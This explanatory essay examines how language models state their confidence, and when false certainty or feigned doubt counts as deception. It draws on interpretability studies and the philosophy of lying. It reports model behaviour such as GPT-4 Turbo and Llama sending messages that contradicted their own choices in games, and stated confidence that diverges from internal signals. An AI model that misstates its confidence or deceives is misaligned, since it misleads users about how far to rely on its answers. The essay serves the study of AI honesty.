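# Feigned Uncertainty and False Certainty as Forms of AI Deception

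## How a language model says how sure it is, and how that can mislead

Large language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model's answer to a question contains a claim and some indication of how far to rely on it. That indication can mislead even when the claim is true. The answer may sound certain when the model's confidence is low, or express doubt when its confidence is very high.

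Suppose a traveller asks a chatbot whether a museum opens on Mondays. The four replies below differ only in the probability the model assigns to the claim and in their wording.

| The model's own confidence that the museum opens | Reply | Confidence the reply conveys | Belief gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | "It certainly opens on Mondays." | about 100% | about +40 points |
| 60% | "It probably opens on Mondays, but check first." | about 60% | about 0 |
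| 99% | "I can't be sure whether it opens on Mondays." | about 50% | about −50 points |
| 99% | "Yes, it opens on Mondays." | about 99% | about 0 |

*Own confidence* is the probability the model itself assigns to a claim, as far as anyone can estimate it separately from the model's answers. Philosophers call this credence. *Stated confidence* is how much confidence an answer conveys, whether through a number, a flat assertion or a *hedge*. A hedge is a word or phrase, such as "probably" or "I think", that lowers stated confidence. "Yes, it opens on Mondays" conveys near-certainty without mentioning confidence. The *belief gap* is stated confidence minus own confidence. Answering "certainly" when own confidence is 60% is *false certainty*, and answering "I can't be sure" when it is 99% is *feigned doubt*.

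None of these gaps depends on whether the museum really opens on Mondays. *Calibration* does depend on the facts. A speaker is calibrated if claims stated with 70% confidence turn out true 70% of the time, and likewise at every other level p:

P(claim is true | stated confidence = p) = p

Checking calibration takes many claims, because any single claim is either true or false. The check doesn't measure what the speaker believed, so a speaker can be badly calibrated and still sincere. An *honest error* is a wrong or badly calibrated statement that matches the speaker's own confidence, or differs from it only because the speaker misjudged that confidence or worded the statement badly. If a model learned from an outdated guidebook, is 97% sure and says "certainly", its mistake about the museum is honest. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way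 Forward*, use "honest mistakes" for cases like this, where a model is genuinely confident and wrong. They argue that only more knowledge can fix such mistakes, whereas a model could in principle report its uncertainty faithfully without knowing which of its answers are wrong.

### From word probabilities to "I'm 95% sure"

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the tokens so far. The software picks one, often by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Asked about the museum, a model might give "Yes" a probability of 0.6, "No" 0.3, and spread the rest over other openings. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026), a study of machine translation, takes two measures of confidence from this process. One is the probability of the chosen token, and the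 other is the entropy of the whole distribution, −Σ p log₂ p. Entropy is zero when a single token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out.

Now the traveller asks, "How sure are you?" The model produces its reply by the same procedure as before, and writes "95%" if those characters are a likely continuation. It can't look up the 0.6 and report it. The probability of writing "95%" is a third number, separate from both the 0.6 and the 95%, and it measures how well the characters fit as text. That fit depends partly on what people have written about their own confidence and on what the developers' later training rewarded.

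A language model's stated confidence can draw on an evaluation of its answer that is largely separate from the probabilities that produced the answer. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, showed the open model Gemma 3 27B trivia questions with its own answers and asked it to rate its confidence. They then examined its activations, the internal numbers a model computes at each position in the text. Information about confidence was already present at the line break just after the answer, before anything in the text indicated that a rating would be requested. When the researchers copied the activations at that line break from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, the stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. Six measures built from token probabilities together explained only 10% of the variation in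 stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%.

The confidence a model states may not reflect that evaluation. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied three smaller open models. They looked for one direction in the activations that predicts how often a model gets a question right over 50 attempts, and another that predicts its stated confidence. The two directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04, where 1 would mean the same direction. By adding or subtracting a confidence vector, they could raise Mistral-7B's average stated confidence on mathematics questions from 65% to 99% or lower it to 23%. In Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, the correlation between how unsure Llama 3.1 8B's answers sounded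 and how much its repeated answers varied in meaning depended on the questions. It was 0.59 on one trivia set and 0.05 on another.

These results are compatible, because a model's stated confidence can be informative and still be easy to change. Gemma's ratings separated its right answers from its wrong ones better than chance. All the models here are small enough for outsiders to examine internally, and the largest commercial systems may behave differently.

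### What the model computes, what it says, what the reader hears

Judging a model's reply requires distinguishing three levels of confidence: the level its internal signals suggest, the level its wording expresses, and the level the reader perceives. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) studied all three in seven languages in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*.

Native speakers of several languages read 560 answers containing expressions of confidence and estimated the lowest and highest confidence the AI seemed to have. The average range was 23 percentage points wide for English expressions and 29 for Hindi. Italian and Hindi speakers read more confidence into the weakest expressions than speakers of the other languages did, while Japanese speakers read less into the strongest.

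For the model's side, 23 open models answered multiple-choice questions, and the researchers compared four signals: the probability of the chosen option letter, the agreement among ten repeated answers (*resampling*), the hedge the model wrote, and the percentage it wrote. They scored each by expected calibration error. This sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the distance between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages those distances, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

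ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − confidence in bin|

Option-letter probabilities did best, followed by resampling, then hedges, and written percentages did worst. Some written percentages were below 25% on questions with four options. These make no sense as reports of belief, because the highest probability a model assigns to any of four options must be at least 25%. Clumsy use of the scale seems a better explanation than feigned doubt.

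The ranking changed when Terranova and colleagues removed the answer options and let models answer freely. Token probabilities then had a larger error than hedges (0.537 against 0.490), because the probability of free text partly depends on how fluent the wording is. An internal signal is therefore evidence of a model's confidence, but it can also mislead. The researchers scored every signal against the correct answers, so a poor score shows miscalibration but not whether the model misreported its confidence. The models they tested were much smaller than the leading systems, with between 1 and 32 billion parameters.

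The same three quantities diverge in newer commercial models. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, used a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and a model must pick it out of 24. Token probabilities averaged 0.97, but the model was right 53% of the time. When the researchers asked separately how likely each candidate piece was, the answers tracked accuracy much better. Yet the models left much of this uncertainty out of their messages during the task. GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on only 3.5% of instructions, and GPT-5 on 16.7%. People who saw only the model's ordinary messages accepted 78% of its wrong placements. That fell to 36% when the researchers added precise descriptions of the pieces and hedged the moves they already knew to be wrong.

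Readers also infer confidence from things that have little to do with it, such as the length of an explanation. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer even when the extra length didn't improve accuracy. Their experiments used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, which are now old models.

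Words for probability are also ambiguous. People use and interpret "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, according to studies that Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) review in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to put numbers on eleven such expressions. The models ranked them as people do and mostly gave similar values, but placed "possible" at about 51%, where the human average is 37%. A traveller asking a model about a museum has no key to what these words mean, but researchers can avoid the problem by supplying one. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) defines "Likely" as 60 to 70% and "Almost certain" as 90 to 100%.

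Ji and colleagues define verbal uncertainty as one minus the probability a listener would assign to the claim after hearing the utterance in context. By this definition, "Bournemouth" conveys more confidence than "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth", and no list of hedge words is needed. But stated confidence then depends on which listener one has in mind. It is sensible for a judge to assume an ordinary reader of the language in that setting and to use a range of values instead of a single number.

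Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether models use hedges consistently, so that a given model's "perhaps" always means, for example, 80% confidence. They tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions. For each hedge a model used, they computed the model's average confidence, estimated by resampling, and checked how well that average predicted its confidence when it used the same hedge elsewhere. For GPT-5, the typical error was 11 percentage points within one kind of task and 26 across different kinds. Someone who learns what "perhaps" means from a model's trivia answers therefore cannot safely assume it means the same in its medical answers.

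### What linguists mean by hedging

The linguistic study of hedges goes back at least to George Lakoff, who wrote in 1972 about words that make things "fuzzier or less fuzzy". A speaker can call a penguin "sort of a bird" without having any doubt about penguins. The survey *Hedging* traces how later linguists widened the term to cover a speaker's *commitment*, meaning how firmly the speaker stands behind a claim. Prince, Frader and Bosk separated "approximators", as in "his feet were sort of blue", from "shields", as in "I think his feet were blue". Shields are the kind that matter for stated confidence. According to the survey, an expression is a hedge only in context, which is a reason to distrust any method that merely counts words like "may".

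A person can believe a claim without being willing to commit to it. An expert, for example, may be 95% sure of a diagnosis and still decline to put it in writing. *Prudence, Precision, and Politeness* (Hyland, 2005) defines a hedge as marking either a lack of commitment to the truth of a claim or a desire not to express that commitment categorically. In the second case, the writer may have no doubt at all. Hyland gives three reasons for hedging in academic prose: to state a claim with the precision the evidence allows, to protect the writer in case the claim proves wrong, and to leave readers room to disagree. A single hedge often serves several of these purposes, and he thinks it is often impossible to isolate one motive.

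How much writers hedge also depends on the customs of their field and genre. In Hyland's sample of research articles, philosophers hedged 18.5 times per thousand words and physicists 9.6 times, and articles contained nearly three times as many hedges as textbooks on the same subjects. Language models learn from such text, so a model could learn to hedge in one genre and assert in another even when it is equally confident in both. Ulmer and colleagues found that the uncertainty expressions of five commercial models depended heavily on subject and conversational context. Some belief gaps will come from writing habits that models learned from their training text.

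### Motives, and the order of the questions

A gap between stated and actual confidence raises the suspicion of deception when it serves some purpose. A speaker can feign certainty to persuade or to appear competent, and can feign doubt to avoid blame, commitment or open disagreement. Ulmer and colleagues cite research showing that people strengthen claims to persuade, and hedge more when speaking to those of higher status and when the consequences are serious.

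A model's "motive" may be no more than what its training rewarded. After a model has learned from a large body of text, developers usually train it further with rewards, many of them based on people's ratings of its answers. If raters prefer confident answers to hesitant ones, this training makes confident wording more likely, whatever the model's own confidence. Terranova and colleagues note that the automated raters used in such training tend to reward high confidence. A model can therefore come to sound more certain than its knowledge warrants, even if it has no wish to impress anyone.

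A judge should take four questions in order, because each depends on the answers before it.

1. What did the model say? The reply, read in context, has to become a range of stated confidence.
2. What did the model believe? The estimate must come from something other than the reply, such as resampling, activations, or the *reasoning trace*, the text a model writes while working on a problem before it answers.
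3. Do the two differ by more than the uncertainty in both estimates?
4. If so, why? Honest error competes here with the motives above, and philosophers' definitions of lying bear on what else a gap needs before it counts as deceptive.

In the museum case, suppose readers take "certainly" to mean 90 to 100%, and resampling puts the model's own confidence between 50 and 70%. The gap is then at least 20 points, so the fourth question is worth asking. If the model had said "probably", which readers might take to mean 55 to 80%, the two ranges would overlap and would not establish a gap that needs explaining.

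## When a misstatement of confidence is a lie

A model that says a museum "certainly" opens on Mondays when it is only 60% confident has overstated its confidence. Whether it has lied is harder to say, because most definitions of lying leave out degrees of confidence. Under the traditional definition given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a person lies when they make a statement to someone else that they believe to be false, intending the other person to believe it. The statement itself may be true. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He thinks this is false, so he has lied, even though the comrade happens to be there.

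In *Lying as a scalar phenomenon*, Marsili (2014) objects that the traditional definition of lying assumes a speaker believes a claim to be either true or false, when many people hold neither belief. In one of his examples, Erwin asks Niels whether his cat is dead. Niels thinks it 60% likely that the cat is dead, but answers "No". Because Niels does not flatly believe that the cat is dead, he has not lied by the traditional definition, even though he said the opposite of what he was inclined to think.

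### More confident that it is false than that it is true

The philosopher Thomas Carson had already proposed two looser conditions. Under the stricter one, a liar believes the claim is false or probably false. Marsili replies that if "probably" means something like 75%, Niels still doesn't count as a liar, and that there is no good reason to set the threshold there. Under the weaker one, a liar only has to lack the belief that the claim is true. This counts Niels as a liar, but also anyone who makes a claim without having a view on whether it is true. Marsili proposes a condition between the two, that a speaker lies only if they are more confident that the claim is false than that it is true. He calls lies told from partial belief *graded-belief lies*.

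If a model says "The museum opens on Mondays" without a hedge and its confidence in the claim is 40%, the statement is a lie by Marsili's condition, though a milder one than if its confidence were zero. At 50% or 70% it is not a lie, because the model does not rate the claim more likely false than true. Marsili doubts that anyone can feel the difference between 49% and 51%, and he wants the speaker to lean perceptibly towards thinking the claim false. An estimate of 48% from resampling would therefore not be enough to call the statement a lie.

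Whether it is a lie to assert something flatly at 50% confidence is contested. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that people who are agnostic about a claim and assert it without qualification are lying. At 70%, some philosophers would see nothing wrong. Mandelkern and Dorst (2022), in *Assertion is Weak*, argue that asserting something takes no more confidence than believing it, and that believing it takes relatively little. Trpin, Dobrosovestnova and Götzendorfer, in *Lying, more or less*, likewise see nothing particularly wrong with a weatherman who sees a 70% chance of sun and simply says that it will be sunny. If they are right, an unhedged answer in casual conversation may convey much less than near-certainty, and a judge should treat it as stating a correspondingly wider range of confidence.

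### "Certainly" and "perhaps"

The model in the museum example, however, said "certainly" rather than making an unhedged statement. In *Lying and Certainty*, Marsili extends his account to statements that express a degree of belief. He imagines a politician who is 75% confident that a country has weapons of mass destruction. "Certainly it has them" overstates his confidence by 25 points, and "Perhaps it has them", which Marsili places at 50%, understates it by the same amount. Yet people tend to find the first statement more insincere. "Perhaps" sounds as if the speaker is being careful not to claim more than they know.

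Marsili explains the asymmetry by the speaker's commitment, which words like "certainly" and "perhaps" raise or lower along with stated confidence. Someone who says "certainly" is more committed, so insincerity is a more serious breach. Van Elswyk's *Hedged testimony* gives a related account, in which a hedge reduces the speaker's responsibility and also changes what the hearer is entitled to believe. Two misstatements can therefore differ in seriousness even when the gap between stated and actual confidence is the same.

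Hedging an insincere statement enough can keep it from being a lie. In Marsili's example, Pablo is certain that it is not raining in Madrid but says, "Maybe it is raining in Madrid." This is misleading, but if someone later blames him, Pablo can answer that he only raised a possibility. That defense is much weaker if he says "probably," and Marsili counts it as a lie to say that something is probably true when one is sure it is false.

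The opposite case, overstated confidence, is closer to the museum example. Pablo has no idea whether it is raining, but says "It is definitely raining in Madrid." Marsili thinks that Pablo is guessing or bluffing, and that the strong wording does not make this a lie. By the same reasoning, a model that says "certainly" when it is only 60% confident has misled the traveller without lying about the museum.

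That verdict depends on reading "certainly" as strengthening the claim about the museum. A speaker can also use such words to describe their own state of mind, and then, as Marsili accepts, the ordinary condition for lying applies to that description. "I am 95% sure" is most naturally a description of this kind. If the model takes its confidence to be nearer 60%, it is describing itself in a way it thinks is false, which is a lie even on the traditional definition. Trpin and colleagues make the same point about their weatherman, who would lie in the traditional sense if he reported a 50% chance of sun. If the model has misjudged its own confidence, the same words are an honest error. Explicit percentages are therefore easier to identify as lies than adverbs are, provided the speaker has some access to the number they should have given.

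### Krauss: leaving the hearer worse off

Krauss (2017), in *Lying, risk and accuracy*, thinks a definition of lying should identify what liars deserve blame for. People need accurate beliefs to get what they want, and a liar expects to make the hearer's beliefs less accurate. Krauss calls this expected loss of accuracy *expected epistemic damage* and proposes it as a necessary condition for lying. On his account, the speaker must expect that the hearer, if they trust the statement at all, will end up with a less accurate degree of belief in it. The expected damage depends on the speaker's own confidence in the statement, not on whether it is true.

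Krauss compares the requirement that a liar outright disbelieve their statement to a law that defined theft as taking property worth at least $100. Someone who takes $40 has done the same kind of wrong on a smaller scale, and Krauss thinks the same is true of someone who says it won't rain while 60% confident that it will. Against Marsili, he describes a speaker who is 51% confident in a claim and a hearer who is 50% confident. The speaker asserts the claim flatly, expecting the hearer's confidence to rise to 80%. Under Marsili's condition the speaker isn't lying, because they think the claim is more likely true than false. But the hearer's confidence was already almost exactly what the speaker thinks it should be, and at 80% it would be far too high.

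A standard measure of accuracy makes this precise, although Krauss does not commit himself to one. The Brier score of a degree of belief is its squared distance from the truth, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Let c be the speaker's own confidence. The score the speaker expects for a hearer at confidence h is

c(1 − h)² + (1 − c)h² = (h − c)² + c(1 − c)

The last term is the same before and after the statement. If the hearer moves from h₀ to h₁, the expected damage is therefore

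(h₁ − c)² − (h₀ − c)²

In Krauss's example, this comes to 0.29² − 0.01², or about 0.08. The table applies the formula to a traveller who starts at 50% and moves to 95% after hearing "The museum opens on Mondays."

| Model's own confidence | Meets Marsili's condition? | Expected damage | Meets Krauss's condition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | yes | 0.29 | yes |
| 50% | no | 0.20 | yes |
| 70% | no | 0.02 | yes |

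The result in the last row depends on how confident the traveller becomes. If they stopped at 85%, the statement would bring them closer to the model's 70% than they were before, so it would do no expected damage. It would do expected damage only if their confidence rose above 90%. Whether an overstatement meets Krauss's condition can thus depend on how trusting the listener is and what they already thought.

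*Lying, Accuracy, and Credence* (Benton 2018) uses that dependence to object to Krauss's account. In the first case, the speaker is certain that a claim is true and denies it to someone who is already certain that it is false. The hearer cannot become any less accurate, so the speaker does not meet Krauss's condition, yet has plainly lied. In the second case, the hearer is only 90% sure that the claim is false, and the same words meet the condition, although the speaker's state of mind is the same. In the third case, speaker and hearer are both 80% confident that the claim is true, and the speaker asserts it, expecting to raise the hearer's confidence a little. On Krauss's account, this speaker is blameworthy for the same reason as a liar, despite trying to tell the truth.

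In *Immoral lies and partial beliefs*, Marsili bases his reply to Krauss on the first case. Krauss wants a definition of lying to explain why lies are wrong. Marsili answers that the definition must first cover what people call lies, because a feature that some lies lack cannot be what makes all of them wrong. He thinks intuitions about the speaker at 51% are unclear, as one would expect so near the borderline. In his view, lying is wrong because it violates a norm of sincerity, and the violation is more severe the surer the speaker is that the claim is false.

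Benton leaves room for Krauss's idea. Most lies are also attempts to deceive, and he suggests that the blame for the attempt grows with the risk imposed on the hearer. His first case seems to me decisive against defining lying by expected damage, but expected damage is still useful for judging false certainty. A chatbot that says "certainly" when it is 70% confident is endorsing the answer it considers more likely, but it does what Krauss describes by making the user more confident than the model itself is.

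### Lies that only need to create doubt

Some lies succeed without convincing anyone. Marsili gives the example of Pietro, who has won a lottery and is about to post his ticket to the right address. Luca wants to steal the ticket, so he tells Pietro a different address. He doesn't expect Pietro to believe him, only to become unsure enough to go to an internet café and check, leaving the ticket behind. The philosopher Roy Sorensen calls such statements *knowledge-lies*, meaning lies that aim to stop the hearer from knowing that a claim is false, but not to make the hearer believe it.

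Sorensen took these cases to show that a lie need not be intended to deceive. Marsili sides with the critics who reply that lowering someone's confidence in a truth is already a way of deceiving them. He adds that people are less inclined to act on a belief when they are less confident in it, so a manipulator may only need to create doubt. A model can do this by feigning doubt itself. If it knows the museum opens on Mondays but says "I'm really not sure", the traveller may stay home even though they still think it probably opens. Luca asserts a falsehood about the address, whereas the model misstates only its own confidence, but both have the same kind of effect on the hearer.

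### Why partial lies may do more damage

If a liar is only fairly sure that a claim is false, the claim will sometimes turn out to be true, which makes the lie easier to deny. Trpin and colleagues imagine that their weatherman wants an empty golf course, so he forecasts rain although the chance is only 30%. If the sun shines, he can say that forecasts are never completely reliable. Listeners would catch him much sooner if he lied about things he was certain of.

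To study the long-run effect, they simulated a game with eleven coins, whose chances of landing heads run from 0 to 100% in steps of ten. A magician picks one and announces before each toss how it will land. The player tries to work out which coin it is, learning from both the announcements and the tosses. Trust in the magician, τ, starts at 0.5 and follows his record:

τ = (correct announcements + 1) ÷ (all announcements + 2)

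For each coin, the player takes the probability of hearing "tails" to be

τ × P(tails) + (1 − τ) × P(heads)

and revises their beliefs by Bayes' rule. The researchers ran 500 tosses at a time, 1,000 times for each setting, and measured the player's inaccuracy with Brier scores.

Lies of medium strength did the most harm, such as when the magician kept announcing "tails" for a coin that landed heads 70 or 80% of the time. When he lied about a coin that always landed heads, the player soon learned to reverse whatever he said. When the coin was fair, the player learned to ignore him.

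The formula also shows how much this result depends on the set-up. With the 70% coin, constant announcements of "tails" lower the player's trust to about 0.3. The player then expects to hear "tails" with probability 0.58 if the coin is the 70% one, but 0.62 if it is the 80% one. The player therefore treats every repetition as fresh evidence for the wrong coin, though the magician has said nothing new. A human listener would probably notice that the magician always says the same thing. The player can also check each announcement immediately, which people asking a chatbot about history or medicine rarely do. The harm shrank when the magician lied less often. The simulation makes it plausible that partial lies can do more damage than outright ones, but does not show how often they do.

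A result more relevant to false certainty is that the magician did almost as much damage when he always named the more likely side, and so told the truth as he saw it, as when he lied. Trust settled near 0.7 instead of 0.3, and the player's calculation came out the same. In this model, the harm comes from stating uncertain things without qualification, whether or not the speaker names the more likely side.

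### Four hard cases

Suppose the traveller asks about Mondays and a model that is 99% confident of the answer replies "I don't know." Taken literally, this is a claim about the speaker that the speaker thinks is false, so it is a lie if it is meant to be believed. The exception is a code that both sides understand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a servant who tells an unwelcome visitor "Madam is not at home", which the visitor understands to mean that she does not wish to see him. A model's "I can't say" might work this way where users recognise it as a refusal, but it is doubtful that "I don't know" does.

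Suppose instead that the model says "It may open on Mondays." This is true, since what is nearly certain is also possible, but it suggests that the model doesn't know anything more definite. Marsili cites the story of Saint Athanasius, whose pursuers failed to recognise him and asked whether Athanasius was nearby. "He is not far from here," he said, and they hurried on. Most philosophers call this misleading rather than lying, because the speaker believes what he says. A minority call it a lie when a speaker deliberately uses a true statement to imply a falsehood. The difference matters little to the traveller, but an auditor who checks only whether the model's hedges are literally true will miss this kind of feigned doubt.

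The model might also decline to answer. On the traditional definition there are no lies of omission, because a lie needs a statement. Silence can be a statement if convention makes it one. A prospective juror in California was found guilty of perjury after he failed to raise his hand in response to questions, which counted as answering no. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points out that a speaker can also deceive without lying, by leaving something out. An open refusal ("I won't answer that") need not deceive, since the user can still suppose that the model knows the answer. A refusal that claims ignorance does misstate the model's confidence, just as "I don't know" would.

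The last case is a speaker who does not care whether the claim is true. Harry Frankfurt calls such speech *bullshit*. In Marsili's example, a politician who has no idea what "LGBT" stands for tells a journalist that LGBT rights are of central importance to his party. He wants to look informed and has no view on whether his statement is true. Marsili says the politician is not lying, because he has no belief for the statement to contradict.

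A language model's stated confidence may fail to reflect an underlying confidence for two reasons. The model may have no settled confidence in the claim, so its statement has nothing to misreport. Or it may have a fairly definite confidence that doesn't influence whether it writes "certainly" or "perhaps". Miao and Ungar found that the internal directions for accuracy and for stated confidence were nearly perpendicular in three small models, which is compatible with the second possibility. Such a model regularly misstates its confidence without any purpose, so "indifferent" describes it better than "lying".

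### Does deception need intent?

This leaves open whether a misleading statement that is not a lie is deceptive. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, the standard view in philosophy is that deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to have a false belief. Here, the false belief is often about the speaker, as when the traveller thinks the model is sure.

Some AI researchers have adopted this view. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) defines deception by a language model as a deliberate attempt to conceal or fabricate information to create or maintain a belief that the model itself considers false. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) requires that the model privately represent the facts accurately while it misleads, and advises caution with words like "deception" where experiments cannot establish this. Whether models have beliefs at all is disputed. *The MASK Benchmark*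 (2025) treats a model as believing something when its answers stay consistent across related questions, and finds that larger models are consistent more often.

Intent is harder to establish than belief, but it can be tested through behaviour. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes a definition by Ward and colleagues, in which an agent intends an outcome if it acts as it does to bring that outcome about. The test is whether the agent would have been just as content to act differently if the outcome were guaranteed anyway. Suppose a model says "certainly" to a hesitant user. If it drops the word whenever the user is bound to accept its answer, it was probably using the word to win acceptance. If it says "certainly" to everyone, the word may be a habit of style.

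Other definitions don't require intent. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) counts signals as deceptive if they lead the receiver to form false beliefs and to act in ways that benefit the system, regardless of what, if anything, happens in the system's "mind". In *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Spontaneous Rational Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) borrow a similar definition from the study of animals, in which the signal must misrepresent something and the sender must stand to gain from misleading the receiver.

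Taylor and Bergen tested eight models in simple two-player games. The model chose A or B and sent the other player a message, and then the other player chose. They counted a message as deceptive whenever it contradicted the model's choice. In a game where one side's gain was the other's loss, GPT-4 Turbo sent such messages in 23 of 144 runs and Llama 3 70B in 71. When the other player had already chosen, so that the message could change nothing, the counts fell to 0 and 25. One would expect that drop if the false messages were meant to influence the other player. But in a game where both players did best by coordinating, the two models still misreported their choices 19 and 61 times, which would rarely have helped them. Some of the contradictions probably came from confusion. The models are now old, so the experiment is more useful for its method than for its rates.

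A definition of deception that requires a benefit to the sender is hard to apply to a chatbot, which has no obvious interests. Krstić (2023), in *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception*, drops that requirement too, and asks whether misleading is the *function* of the behaviour, roughly the effect that caused it to spread or persist. Low-ranking males of one monkey species sometimes give a leopard alarm when a rival tries to join the group, and the others flee into the trees. This false alarm is deception because its function is to mislead, whereas a monkey that gives the same call after mistaking a bush for a leopard has made an error.

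If this reasoning extends to language models, training could play the role that natural selection plays for the monkeys. Suppose raters rewarded "certainly" because it led them to overestimate how reliable the answers were. The word would then have become common in the model's answers because it misled people, and on Krstić's view it would be deceptive even if nothing in the model aims to deceive. It would not be deceptive if the raters merely liked brisk prose and any false impression was a side effect. The reply reads the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires evidence about how the model was trained.

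Park and colleagues' well-known definition of deception looks only at effects. It covers any systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) calls this definition useful for classifying risks but too coarse to explain why a model misled anyone, since a model may repeat a common misconception simply because its training made those words likely. Knowing the effect may be enough for someone deciding whether to rely on a chatbot's "certainly", but calling that word a lie also requires knowing how confident the model was and whether it had any access to that confidence.

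## Why calibration cannot tell deception from error

A model that says the museum "certainly" opens on Mondays may be less confident than it sounds, or it may be that confident and overrate what it knows. A *belief-relative standard* separates these cases because it compares the speaker's stated confidence with their actual confidence. A *world-relative standard* compares stated confidence with how often such claims turn out to be true. Calibration is a world-relative standard, and it is much easier to apply than a belief-relative one because it requires only a list of the model's statements and an answer key.

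*What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993) distinguishes *consistency*, the match between a forecast and the forecaster's own judgment, from *quality*, the match between forecasts and the weather that followed. It separates both from *value*, the benefit people get from acting on a forecast. A forecaster who thinks rain is 40% likely but announces 70% to avoid blame if it rains has given an inconsistent forecast, whatever the weather does.

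*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for AI systems. It defines an answer as truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one the speaker considers most probable. In its example, a football referee has linesmen who are right 99% of the time. When they wrongly report an offside and he gives it, his call is honest but not truthful. A second referee has perfect linesmen but wrongly believes they have been bribed, so he overrules a correct report. He is honest too. The first referee lacked information and the second misjudged the information he had, but neither misreported what he thought.

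This definition covers only the speaker's best guess. A model that is 60% sure the museum will open and says it "certainly" will still counts as honest, because it considers opening more likely than not. Friedl and colleagues note that someone can instead ask for the speaker's credence, which would require a different definition of honesty. The natural change is to require the speaker's stated confidence to match its actual confidence.

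The relation between the two standards is simple to write down. Take all the claims that a speaker states with the same confidence s. Let b be the speaker's average own confidence in those claims, and f the fraction of them that are true. Then

s − f = (s − b) + (b − f)

The left side is the calibration error at that level of confidence. On the right, s − b is the average belief gap, and b − f is the speaker's misjudgment of the world. A calibration check measures only their sum. *Representation Engineering* (2023) similarly attributes false statements either to "capability failures", where the model's beliefs are wrong, or to dishonesty, where its statements don't match its beliefs.

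### Ninety percent sure, sixty percent right

Suppose a model is 90% sure of each of 100 claims, and 60 of them are true. If it reports 90% every time, it is sincere but badly calibrated, and the formula gives a calibration error of 0 + 0.3 = 0.3. If it insincerely reports 60% every time, it understates its confidence by 30 points on each claim. It is then perfectly calibrated, with an error of −0.3 + 0.3 = 0, because the understatement cancels its overconfidence.

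The *Brier score*, which the previous section applied to a single belief, gives the same verdict as calibration here. Over N claims, it is the mean squared distance between stated probability and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (stated probability − outcome)²

Outcomes count as 1 or 0, and lower scores are better. A speaker who is always certain and always right scores 0, one who says 50% to everything scores 0.25, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1.

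When the model outputs "90%", each true claim has a penalty of 0.1² = 0.01 and each false one has a penalty of 0.9² = 0.81, for an average of 0.33. When it outputs "60%", the penalties are 0.16 and 0.36, for an average of 0.24. So the model scores better on both measures when it misreports.

A belief gap is a reason to ask why a model's statement and its belief differ, and the answer can be harmless. Suppose a model is 90% sure of certain claims but says 60%, and 60% of them are true. The model might be hedging to avoid blame and happen to land on the right number. A developer could also have added a correction that turns every 90% into 60%. The model's statements would still differ from its beliefs, but users would get a better number and few people would call it deception. The model's knowledge of its own record can't explain the gap, because a model that knew only 60% of such claims were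 true should lower its own confidence to 60%, and its statement would then match its belief.

### Seventy-five percent on everything

In the first example the model's beliefs were wrong, but misreports can also escape a calibration check when the beliefs are perfectly calibrated. Suppose a model has 100% confidence in its answers to 50 questions, all of them right, and 50% confidence in its answers to 50 others, of which 25 are right. It reports 75% confidence in all 100 answers. Since 75 are right, its reports are perfectly calibrated. Yet each report is 25 points away from the model's actual confidence, with feigned doubt on the first 50 answers and false certainty on the rest.

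| Speaker | Own confidence | Stated confidence | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed, reports its own confidence | 100% on 50 claims, 50% on 50 | 100% on 50 claims, 50% on 50 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Informed, says 75% throughout | 100% on 50 claims, 50% on 50 | 75% on all | 0 | 0.1875 |
| Less informed, reports its own confidence | 75% on all | 75% on all | 0 | 0.1875 |

The Brier score does worsen this time, from 0.125 to 0.1875. To see why, sort the claims by stated confidence and split the score into two parts:

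Brier score = Σ share × (stated − fraction true)² + Σ share × fraction true × (1 − fraction true)

"Share" is the fraction of all claims that fall in each group. The first part is a calibration penalty, which is zero in every row of the table. The second part is small when a speaker sorts claims into groups that are nearly all true or nearly all false. The model gave every answer the same number, so its numbers didn't distinguish answers it knew from answers it was guessing at. A user would want that distinction because it shows which answers need checking.

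But an auditor who sees a score of 0.1875 cannot conclude that the model was hiding something. A speaker who knows less, and is honestly 75% sure of each answer, gets the same score. The model and this speaker made the same statements about the same facts, so any formula that uses only statements and outcomes will give them the same result. Telling them apart also requires an estimate of what each believed.

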